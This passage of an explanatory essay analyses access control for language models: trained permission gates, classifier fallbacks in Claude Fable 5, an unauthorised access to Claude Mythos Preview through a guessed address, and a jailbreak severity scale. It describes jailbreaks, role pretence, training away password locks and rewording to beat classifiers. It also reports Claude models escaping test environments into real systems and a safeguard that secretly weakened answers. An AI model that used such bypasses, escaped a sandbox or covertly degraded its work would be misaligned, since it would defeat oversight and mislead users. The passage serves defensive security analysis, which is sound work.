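| Fine-tuned on Spider | 0.878 | 0.646 | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on the kind of database the model had trained on, but most of the advantage disappeared on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies. The fine-tuned Mistral let through about 7% of the requests it should have refused on Spider and 19% on BIRD. On BIRD, it should also have allowed 44% of the requests it refused, so a payroll officer using it would soon stop trusting its refusals.

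The two-step check was much more reliable on unfamiliar databases. It also improved the answers that legitimate users received. GPT-4o-mini wrote correct SQL for 67.6% of permitted Spider questions with the check, compared with 41.7% without it. The check requires a second model call for every question.

All three designs did worse with longer policies. Between the shortest and longest policies on BIRD, the two-step design's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.69, and the fine-tuned Mistral's fell from 0.77 to 0.55. A real company's permissions are often longer and messier than those in the study, but these models were modest even by 2025 standards, and newer ones may well do better.

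Even the best of these scores would be unacceptable for an ordinary database, which enforces column permissions exactly. The researchers labelled the correct decisions using a conventional program that compared tables and columns with each role's permissions. A company could run the same comparison on the SQL that a model writes, or connect to the database under the user's role and let the database do the check. The team leader then won't see the salaries, whatever query the model writes. Klisura and colleagues favour hybrid systems that combine a model's reasoning with structured enforcement.

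### Keeping the knowledge in separate parts

A database can check permissions column by column because someone has already separated the data. Several groups have tried to separate knowledge in a similar way, inside or around a language model, so that an authorisation gate can withhold part of that knowledge.

If a company keeps its departments' data apart but then trains one model on all of it, it undoes the separation. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes models whose answers follow the company's existing permissions. One way to build them is with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a server can add to a model. The company trains one adapter on the finance data and another on the legal data, and the server loads only those the user is allowed to use. An ordinary program chooses which adapters to load, so no wording of a question can give the user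 access to the legal adapter if the server hasn't loaded it.

Adapters protect only the knowledge they were trained on. When Li and colleagues tested a version of this design, users without permission got the plain base model, which still answered many of the restricted questions. Plain Llama 3.1 scored 48% on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. This matters a great deal for weapons knowledge that the base model picked up from the internet, but hardly matters for a company's private records, which the base model has never seen.

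The number of adapters also grows with the number of permissions. For a 100-billion-weight model, an adapter with 1% as many weights takes up about 1.9 GiB, so 57 of them, one for each MMLU subject, would take up about 108 GiB. A user with several permissions needs several adapters at once, which makes the model harder to serve.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a design that needs fewer resources, with two adapters and a trained module that chooses between them. A request with the correct key goes to the full adapter. One with a wrong or missing key goes to a "defended" adapter that reveals much less personal information. The additions total between 0.79% and 1.34% of the model's original size. An outsider gets a less informative answer instead of a refusal, but the design again relies on a trained component to recognise the key.

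When an assistant looks up documents to answer a question, the simplest gate is in the search program, before the model. The program returns only documents that the user may open. The model never receives the others, so it can't leak them, however somebody words the request. This requires accurate permissions on every document. The model may also invent an answer when the right document is missing, which may mislead the user but doesn't reveal what the document says. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models with filtered documents often answered when they should have refused.

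Filtering whole documents is too coarse when a user may see only part of one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, point out that a filter controls what reaches the model but not how the model uses it. Their method keeps the weights unchanged and shifts the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, using a direction learned for each permission. On medical-system records with four permission levels per role, 0.0% to 2.5% of answers disclosed restricted information.

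Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a related method, steering the model's activations, against users who pretended to have another role. With no access rules, the pretence worked about 90% of the time. Rules in the system prompt cut this to 28–31%. Steering cut it to 8–10% but made answers take 10–25% longer. Even with a secure login and an attacker who has no access to the weights, as the researchers assume, a user who can keep trying is likely to get through before long.

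### Hiding a second model in public weights

All these gates depend on a company running the model on its own servers. Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. They can then remove any filter around it and ignore the login page.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that should still work after the model's weights are published. The key is a list of swaps that exchange parts of the model between layers, rearranging about 5% of the weights without changing their values. In the published order, the weights form an ordinary model, and applying the swaps gives a model with extra abilities.

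Rearranging a finished model would simply ruin it, so the developer has to plan for both arrangements from the start:

1. During the main training, both arrangements learn from the same public data. The swappable weights learn only through the secret arrangement, which pushes the public one to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer then trains only the swappable weights on private data, again through the secret arrangement. A penalty applies whenever this changes the public model's predictions.

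The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million weights, both tiny by current standards. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish and learned to follow instructions, while the public arrangement did neither. The smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies it had memorised with the key, and none without it. Another experiment gave a model three secret levels, each including the ones below it.

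The method requires training the model from scratch, but its other overheads are modest. Training the secret arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation, and the small model needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one. For a model with 100 billion weights, the key would take up about 266 KiB, around 1/7,000 the size of a comparable adapter.

El Feghali and colleagues then attacked their own model. An attacker who knew up to 90% of the swaps recovered almost nothing. One who looked for unusually large or small weights could partly identify which were swappable, but couldn't work out how to rearrange them. Training the public model on half the biographies didn't reveal the other half either.

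The last result is weaker than it looks, because the biographies were invented. Knowing one person's salary and hobby doesn't help in working out another's, so an attacker could succeed only by finding the hidden copy. But with a skill such as chemistry, an attacker who trains the public model on some problems may improve its performance on the rest, either by uncovering the hidden skill or by teaching it from scratch. The researchers didn't run this attack on Spanish or on following instructions. They also say that they have no cryptographic proof and that a well-funded attacker might find a better way to search for the arrangement.

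A leaked key would be impossible to cancel. The developer can train a new model with new swaps, but the old key will always work on the copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

### A tendency to refuse

The main objection to trained permissions is that they don't provide the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder called for. In SudoLM or Chain-of-Authorization, the same weights store the restricted knowledge, determine whether to grant the request and generate the reply. No separate mechanism can withhold the knowledge, so protection depends on the model's learned tendency to write "Sorry" in situations resembling those in its training.

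A small chance of failure adds up when somebody keeps trying. Suppose each rewording of a question has an independent 0.14% chance of getting a restricted answer, a figure typical of the better results for Chain-of-Authorization. Ten attempts then succeed about 1.4% of the time, and a thousand succeed about 75% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers can learn from near misses, which works in their favour. Limiting attempts, as login pages do, therefore still matters, but only the service can apply the limit, and it first has to recognise that a thousand differently worded questions are one attack.

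When a model's weights are public, an attacker can train away the password requirement instead of searching for wording that gets around it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on their own password-locked models and found that a few good examples were often enough to restore most of the hidden ability without the password. Training on one locked skill could also restore others, even some behind different passwords. Poor examples worked less well, but anyone with the weights can keep trying in private, without a service counting the attempts. I think this is a decisive reason not to rely on a trained password to protect dangerous knowledge in a published model.

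Supporters of trained permissions can reasonably reply that outsiders can't retrain a model that stays on a company's servers, unless the company sells retraining as a service. The company can also limit attempts and keep logs. Li and colleagues also argue that external gates are rigid and separate from the model's reasoning, so they can miss how the model combines its knowledge with its input. The payroll question shows that this is a real problem, because a filter that looks for salary figures would not stop the name "Ines".

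Their argument is a stronger case for adding trained permissions to an external gate than for replacing the gate with them. Ordinary code should enforce a rule wherever it can do so exactly, as with database columns, whole documents or separate adapters. It should also limit an AI agent's actions to those its user has permission to take. Where the rule depends on what a question means, a trained component has to make the judgement, either the model itself or an external safety classifier like those in front of Claude Fable 5.

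Trained permissions are most useful among people who aren't trying to break them. For example, a hospital receptionist may be allowed to see a patient's appointments but not the diagnosis, when one letter contains both. If she asks an assistant to write a reminder, a model trained on roles can use the date and leave out the diagnosis, whereas a document filter would have to withhold or reveal the whole letter. The model can also tell her whom to ask for the rest, unlike a bare database error. If it reveals a diagnosis once in a hundred letters, the hospital has a privacy problem that it can measure and may be able to reduce by splitting the letters into separate fields. The same error rate would be intolerable for instructions for making a pathogen, because one person who gets an answer can share it with everybody else.

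## Claude Mythos Preview, reached in 2026 through a guessed address

A company that doesn't trust its model to refuse the wrong people can try to keep those people from reaching it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning.

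Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start over attackers. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws, and about 40 more organisations got access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch*. A handful of unauthorised users reportedly got access on launch day.

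### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group claimed

Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, on 21 April, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). It relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are the best evidence that it had the model.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces much of the source's account. The group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where people look for news of unreleased models. They use bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that AI companies have left exposed. One member had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use some of the company's models and testing software. The group then guessed Mythos's online address from the format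 Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that does training work for AI developers.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other attackers had compromised. It goes too far in concluding that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was. By the source's account, Mercor's data helped the group guess the address, but the group also relied on the contractor's permission to use Anthropic's systems.

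The source also said that the group had used Mythos regularly since launch day, but only for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group supposedly had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models too. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group still had access to Mythos.

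Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of its outside vendors. It said it had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own core systems. Anthropic did not confirm that the group got in, or how. Its statement is also compatible with the claim about other unreleased models, since the vendor's environment might have offered those too.

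Outsiders have guessed at the missing details. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. He may be right about the risk, but the reported route ran through an evaluation contractor, not a Glasswing partner. He also said, without giving evidence, that China must already have Mythos. Kyars (2026) gives a step-by-step "precise public version" in which the vendor's environment accepted the guessed route because it came from the contractor. That is a sensible inference, but nobody with access to the vendor's logs has confirmed it.

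*Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) described the investigation as still open on 27 May. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a cause since then, or explained how and when it ended the group's access.

### Why an address is a poor secret

If the reports are right, Mythos's protection depended partly on people not knowing its address. The principle of open design warns against relying on this, because an address is hard to keep secret. Everyone who legitimately uses a model has its address, and copies end up in programs, logs and instructions for new staff.

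Companies also name things in patterns for convenience. Suppose someone who knows the pattern and the product's name has 500 possible addresses left to try (an invented figure). At one try a second, checking them all takes less than nine minutes. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the name Mythos was public before the launch because a draft blog post had leaked through a misconfigured publishing system.

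Some addresses work as credentials. The links people use to share a document often contain a long random string that nobody could guess, so having the link is good evidence that somebody supplied it. Even then, the link admits anyone who holds it. An address that follows a company's usual naming format has no random string, so an outsider may be able to guess it.

### A valid login for the wrong model

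The contractor reportedly had a genuine login, so authentication may have worked while authorisation failed. Authorisation also failed when Unitree's servers gave a robot's key to anyone with an account.

Take a contractor called Nadia, whose job is to test how two released Claude models handle medical questions. Her vendor's service could check only her login, or it could also check a list of the models assigned to her:

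| Nadia asks for | Gate that checks the login | Gate that checks the login and the model |
|---|---|---|
| a model she is testing | allows it | allows it |
| a model that doesn't exist | "no such model" | "not available to you" |
| Mythos, at a correctly guessed address | allows it | "not available to you" |

With the first gate, Nadia learns from each failed guess that she should try another, and a correct one gets her the model. The second gate gives the same reply to correct and wrong guesses, so she doesn't even learn that the model exists. An attempt limit helps against someone trying hundreds of names, but an educated guess may be right the first time.

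Complete mediation means making this check on every request and not only when Nadia logs in.

The second gate can delay honest testers. Suppose Nadia's manager assigns her to Mythos but nobody updates the list. She gets "not available to you" and can't tell whether she has mistyped the name or lacks permission. If the vendor has only five working days to test a model before release, losing one of them is serious. A page listing the models assigned to her would let her check without revealing any others.

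A per-model check could still have failed in this case. The vendor may have given all its evaluators permission to use every preview model, in which case the gate would have correctly applied a rule that was much too generous. Or the vendor may have used a single credential for all its staff, so that Anthropic could see only that a request came from the vendor. If the vendor was entitled to test Mythos, Anthropic's gate would then have let in anyone on its staff. The claim that the group could reach several unreleased models, if true, fits either explanation better than a slip affecting Mythos alone.

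A shared vendor credential needs a further fix. Anthropic could give each evaluator a separate credential, but it would then have to track who joins and leaves the vendor. Or the vendor could check each person's permissions before passing on a request, but Anthropic would then depend on a gate it doesn't run. The Next Web describes the incident as a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's, and either arrangement would leave some of that gap.

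### What could have raised an alarm

The group reportedly built websites because it expected Anthropic to watch for hacking. A monitor that scans prompts for signs of an attack would have flagged nothing. Such a monitor would be hard to tighten because a legitimate evaluator might also ask a model to build a website.

Recording who was using the model would have been more useful. A program could compare each day's Mythos users with the list of people assigned to it and raise an alarm for anyone not on the list, whatever that person had typed. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes Summer Fowler, who recommends something similar, with logs that show who got in, which model they used and why. The comparison works only if the vendor's records identify individual people.

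Other signs are weaker. A run of requests for models that don't exist suggests guessing, though a single request is probably a typo. A login active in two cities at once may be shared by several people, or it may belong to one person whose company network routes traffic through another country.

A company could also adapt decoy passwords by creating a few false model addresses in its usual format and telling nobody about them. Someone guessing from the format might try a decoy before finding the real model, and the company would know which account to investigate. Decoys don't help if the first guess is right, so they can only supplement the permission check.

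### The risks of letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators need access to a model because its developer can miss problems, especially when hurrying to sell it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, ran workshops on how to provide that access safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. The report came out in May with Google's support and doesn't discuss Mythos.

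It distinguishes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send prompts and read answers. "Grey-box" access adds partial information about how the model computed an answer, and sometimes the ability to train it further. "White-box" access covers everything, including the weights. Deeper access allows better tests, because an evaluator who sees only answers can easily mistake what caused them.

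The centre of the report is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of threat. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access clearly helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Getting round safety rules | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives its purpose |
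|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Read the model's internals | high | medium | medium | n/a |
| Change the model's internals | medium | high | medium | high |
| Use connected tools and networks | n/a | medium | n/a | high |
| Reach the servers that run the model | medium | low | high | high |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. One looks like a mistake, because the matrix marks stolen credentials as not applicable to connected tools and networks, although that category covers login tokens and an earlier list in the same report includes stolen credentials among its risks.

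A bigger limitation is that the matrix rates each type of access regardless of the model. It rates sending prompts among the least risky types overall, and building websites with Mythos requires only prompts. But the main danger of Mythos is what it will do for anyone who can send it a prompt, so even the lowest level of access to such a model deserves strict control. The report allows for this in principle, since it says that ratings may change with context.

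In the report's example of stolen credentials, attackers in August 2025 took login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to copy those records. The report recommends a second login factor, hardware security keys and monitoring for unusual activity. None of these would have stopped the Mythos contractor from using a genuine login. If others in the group were borrowing that login, a hardware key might have helped, because the contractor would have had to be there to use the key.

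The report calls weak revocation "access persistence", when access stays active after the authorised period and someone exploits it. Its example, a contractor's folder of instructions that anyone could open, is weak because there is no evidence that anyone misused it. But unused accounts can easily build up. If evaluation contracts last six weeks on average and accounts stay open for a year, there are almost nine open accounts for every person still working. The report recommends credentials that expire automatically, checklists for departing staff and searches for dormant accounts. Automatic expiry probably wouldn't have helped with Mythos if, as The Next Web reports, the person was still employed by a contractor.

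Excessive privileges fit the Mythos reports best but have no category of their own. The remedies include least privilege and connections limited to a defined evaluation task, and the matrix mentions use beyond the approved scope under access persistence. A future version could usefully treat excessive privileges as a separate risk because they need a different remedy. A stronger login or an earlier expiry date doesn't help when a current employee has too many permissions.

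Cutting off outside evaluators would close the route, but the public would then have to take the developer's word for how dangerous its model is and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators already have trouble getting what they need, according to a British government paper that Hurel and colleagues cite. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluators sufficient access, including, where appropriate, access to versions without safety measures, which would be the worst versions to leak.

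Companies can give fewer people access to a model without working with fewer evaluators. Suppose each person with access has an independent one in a thousand chance of leaking it (again an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak is 95% with 3,000 people and under 10% with 100. An evaluation company may employ hundreds of people but need only five of them on a particular model, and a per-model permission keeps the other staff out.

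Evaluators' environments also have to keep the model in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes separate cases in which Claude models reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third-party test environment and then broke into three organisations' real systems.

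## Claude Fable 5: blocked requests answered by a weaker model

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved partners. On 9 June 2026 it released the successor, a single underlying model, under two names. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, while anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's gate is software that checks every request and, at launch, passed risky ones to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

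A fallback, as Anthropic calls this switch to Opus 4.8, gives a legitimate user an answer where an ordinary refusal would give her none. The answer comes from the best model she could have used the day before Fable 5's release. An attacker gets no more from the fallback than he could have got by choosing Opus 4.8 himself. In Anthropic's own tests of hacking skill, reported in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, Fable 5 with its fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

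### From request to answer

Suppose Farah runs a hospital's booking website. She reads about a security flaw in a program the site uses and asks Fable 5 to write code that breaks in through the flaw, so that she can test her own site.

1. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot misuse, check her request. They also check everything else the model reads, including attached files, search results and saved memories, so text that she never typed can cause a block. They can also stop an answer halfway through.
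2. The cybersecurity classifier flags the request, because attack code is one of the things it looks for.
3. Opus 4.8 receives the same request and answers it in the same conversation, unless its own safeguards block it too.
4. Farah sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays with Opus until she switches back. Switching back may not help, because her original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. She can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation and she can edit her message or send it to a weaker model herself.

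Developers who build their own products on Claude get a different default. Their programs receive a refusal unless they have asked for a fallback. The refusal arrives as a normal response rather than an error, and usually carries a code for the kind of harm the classifier suspected. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five codes:

| Code | What the request might do | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
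|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | help with malware or attack code | no |
| `bio` | help cause biological harm | yes |
| `frontier_llm` | help develop a competing AI model | yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | copy out the model's internal reasoning | yes |
| `general_harms` | break some other usage rule | no |

If the developer has set up a fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks the point where it took over. Once the weaker model has taken over, requests in the same conversation usually go straight to it for about an hour, so the developer doesn't pay for attempts that Fable 5 would probably refuse. If the weaker model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal, so this part of the gate fails closed. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity on the weaker model.

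Developers can easily leave gaps in such a set-up. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, point out that the fallback has to be turned on separately for every request. A "try again" button often builds its own request, and if the programmer forgot the setting there, the user gets a refusal where the rest of the product would have given an answer.

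### OpenAI's rerouting, and the present arrangements

OpenAI had used a similar design a few months earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

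The main difference was that OpenAI's checks acted largely on whole accounts. A user whose account had been flagged could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. Acting on whole accounts makes probing riskier, since a clumsy attacker loses the strong model for everything. It also makes false positives harsher, since a programmer whose one odd request trips the classifier could get a weaker model for all her ordinary work. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

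In early 2026, OpenAI also started rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex requests before all its users could see it happen. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, though request logs named the model that had answered. OpenAI promised notices in its other apps within days. The next section covers Daybreak, its later programme for verified users.

Anthropic now adjusts the fallback to each model and subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds two newer models to the scheme:

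| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 switch to | Opus 5.5 switches to | Opus 5 switches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no switch |
| Frontier AI development | an Opus model | Opus 5 | no switch |

Anthropic aims to send each blocked request to a model that is too weak in that subject to add much danger. Opus 5 can therefore take over biology questions from Fable 5, but it passes some hacking requests down to Opus 4.8. On both Opus models, Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. Competitors could use that reasoning for distillation, which means training their own model to imitate Claude.

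Anthropic also says it is starting to consider "account trust signals" on the Opus models. This is the opposite of OpenAI's approach, which was planning to look less at the account. Whether Farah's request is dangerous depends partly on whether she really runs the website, and no one can tell that from the wording of her request.

### A margin drawn on purpose

A classifier can wrongly block Farah when she asks for help fixing a harmless bug, or it can miss an attacker. A stricter classifier misses fewer attackers but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

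A later Anthropic post shows where the margin falls in cybersecurity. Much of the field is "dual use", meaning the same skill helps attackers and defenders.

| Type of request | Examples | What Fable 5's gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | testing a network by breaking in, writing attack code | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
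| Benign | debugging, installing security patches, reading logs | allow |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk type and some of the benign type. Farah's attack code falls in the high-risk type even though her purpose is defensive. Anthropic expects to block such requests until it can better limit them to people it knows are acting properly.

At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Attackers are rare, so nearly all of those sessions come from innocent users. Suppose a million sessions include 100 attacks and the classifiers catch 99 of them (both figures are invented). If 5% of sessions involve a fallback, 49,901 of those 50,000 sessions (99.8%) come from users who were doing nothing wrong.

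The wide margin may still be justified, because catching one more serious cyberattack might be worth thousands of slightly worse answers. A false positive also harms the user less when a weaker model answers than when the request is refused, which is the best argument for combining a fallback with such a wide margin.

However, the average covers large differences between users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests related to biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A company that used it for accounting might never have seen a fallback, while a student revising for a biology exam would have seen one for most questions.

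Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons for this. Harmless and harmful biology can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Somebody developing a weapon could describe the work as ordinary medicine. Anthropic chose to block nearly all biology at once rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

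Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in August. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked outside experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

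The 85% figure measures only the drop in fallbacks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous material, but it doesn't give the miss rates before and after the change. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer dangerous ones, so this may have been a pure improvement. But making the classifier less strict could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, and outsiders can't tell from the figure how much of the drop came from each.

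Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In November, Fable 5.2 cut blocks by about another 55% compared with Fable 5.1, again in Anthropic's tests. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* notes that in an independent evaluation, a defensive request for a plan to make an application more secure still triggered a switch to Opus 4.8.

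### The bypass that Amazon found

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July.

Anthropic described the finding as minor. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got no further than the safety margin, and that the exposed work was routine defence.

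The comparison is sensible, because an attacker gains little from tricking Fable 5 into doing something a free model would do. But it shows only that the flaws in the report were easy to find, not whether the technique would have failed on harder ones, which is what a government would most want to know. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but this is harder for outsiders to check than the comparison.

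Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, Fable 5 may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the 99% figure to Anthropic. The figure covers only this technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block others. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

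The episode showed that companies and governments had no common way to say how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each bypass, or "jailbreak", on four measures:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools can do the same | speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | works on a single flaw | works on many targets and kinds of attack |
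| Ease of weaponisation | needs skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | already public |

The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0. Reviewers may use their judgement to raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but not to lower it.

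The capability gain from a bypass depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many companies use. A bypass that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this rule, the Amazon finding would apparently be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. The scale is more useful than arguing each case from scratch, but its most important score depends on which other tools the assessor compares and how hard they try with them. A company that scores a bypass of its own model has an obvious interest in finding that a weaker model could have done the same. An outside assessor, or at least a published list of the comparisons, would make the result much easier to trust.

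### Trying again in different words

An attacker whom Fable 5 has refused can reword the request. If each version independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 versions succeeds would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

By comparison, 100 guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. Only one code opens the lock, but an attacker can word a request in an enormous number of ways and needs only one wording that the classifier misjudges.

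Real attempts aren't independent, which can help the defender as well as the attacker. Sending a request 100 times achieves little more than sending it once because, as Bricken and colleagues warn developers, the refused text stays in the conversation and triggers the block again.

Similar wordings also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a classifier misses every request about one dangerous subject in a hundred and catches every request about the other 99, however they are worded. The average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who wants help with one particular subject has a 1% chance of success after 100 versions, instead of the 63% he would have if the attempts were independent, because rewording the request doesn't change whether the classifier misses his subject.

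However, a refusal may show an attacker which part of his request caused trouble, whereas a wrong guess at a random code rules out only that code. If what he learns raises his chance of success on each try by one percentage point after every ten tries, starting from 1%, he has a 99.7% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. Measuring a classifier's strength therefore requires testing by people or programs that keep trying and adapt, because multiplying its error rate on single requests doesn't account for this learning.

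Anthropic ran some tests of this kind before the launch. In one, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and restart whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resisted better than its earlier public models. The company also offered rewards to outsiders, who found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. All these results come from Anthropic, which concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

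To catch them, Anthropic has to look at many requests together. If it stopped each attacker after ten blocked attempts, his chance of success in the 1% example would fall from 63% to under 10%. He could then open ten accounts, and Anthropic would have to notice that the requests from all ten served the same aim. It therefore keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It says it doesn't train models on this data and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Businesses that could use earlier models without Anthropic keeping a copy of their traffic lose some privacy.

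Counting blocked requests would be a poor way to detect attackers. If Farah sends 100 requests a day about her website's security and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, she reaches ten blocks in two days. A better monitor would look for someone who keeps rewording requests for the same forbidden goal. Farah's blocks would be spread across many small jobs, but a security tester who spends a week on one flaw could still look much like an attacker.

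Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to disrupt large-scale probing. At launch it charged nothing when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September it was charging for such blocks on biology, AI development and the extraction of reasoning, where it says false positives are lowest. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $200. This may discourage an amateur, but it won't deter a government or a criminal gang. A researcher blocked by mistake pays for both the refusal and the fallback answer.

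### Answers weakened in secret

The safeguards described so far are visible to the user, but Fable 5 initially had one that wasn't. The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that when the system detected work on frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models, it would make Claude less effective without telling the user. Fable 5 would answer the request itself instead of passing it to Opus, but changed instructions, a small set of retrained weights or steering of its activations would make the answer worse.

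Using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms, and the company argued that enforcing the rule this way avoided helping those most willing to ignore it. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from them, Fable 5 would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that share.

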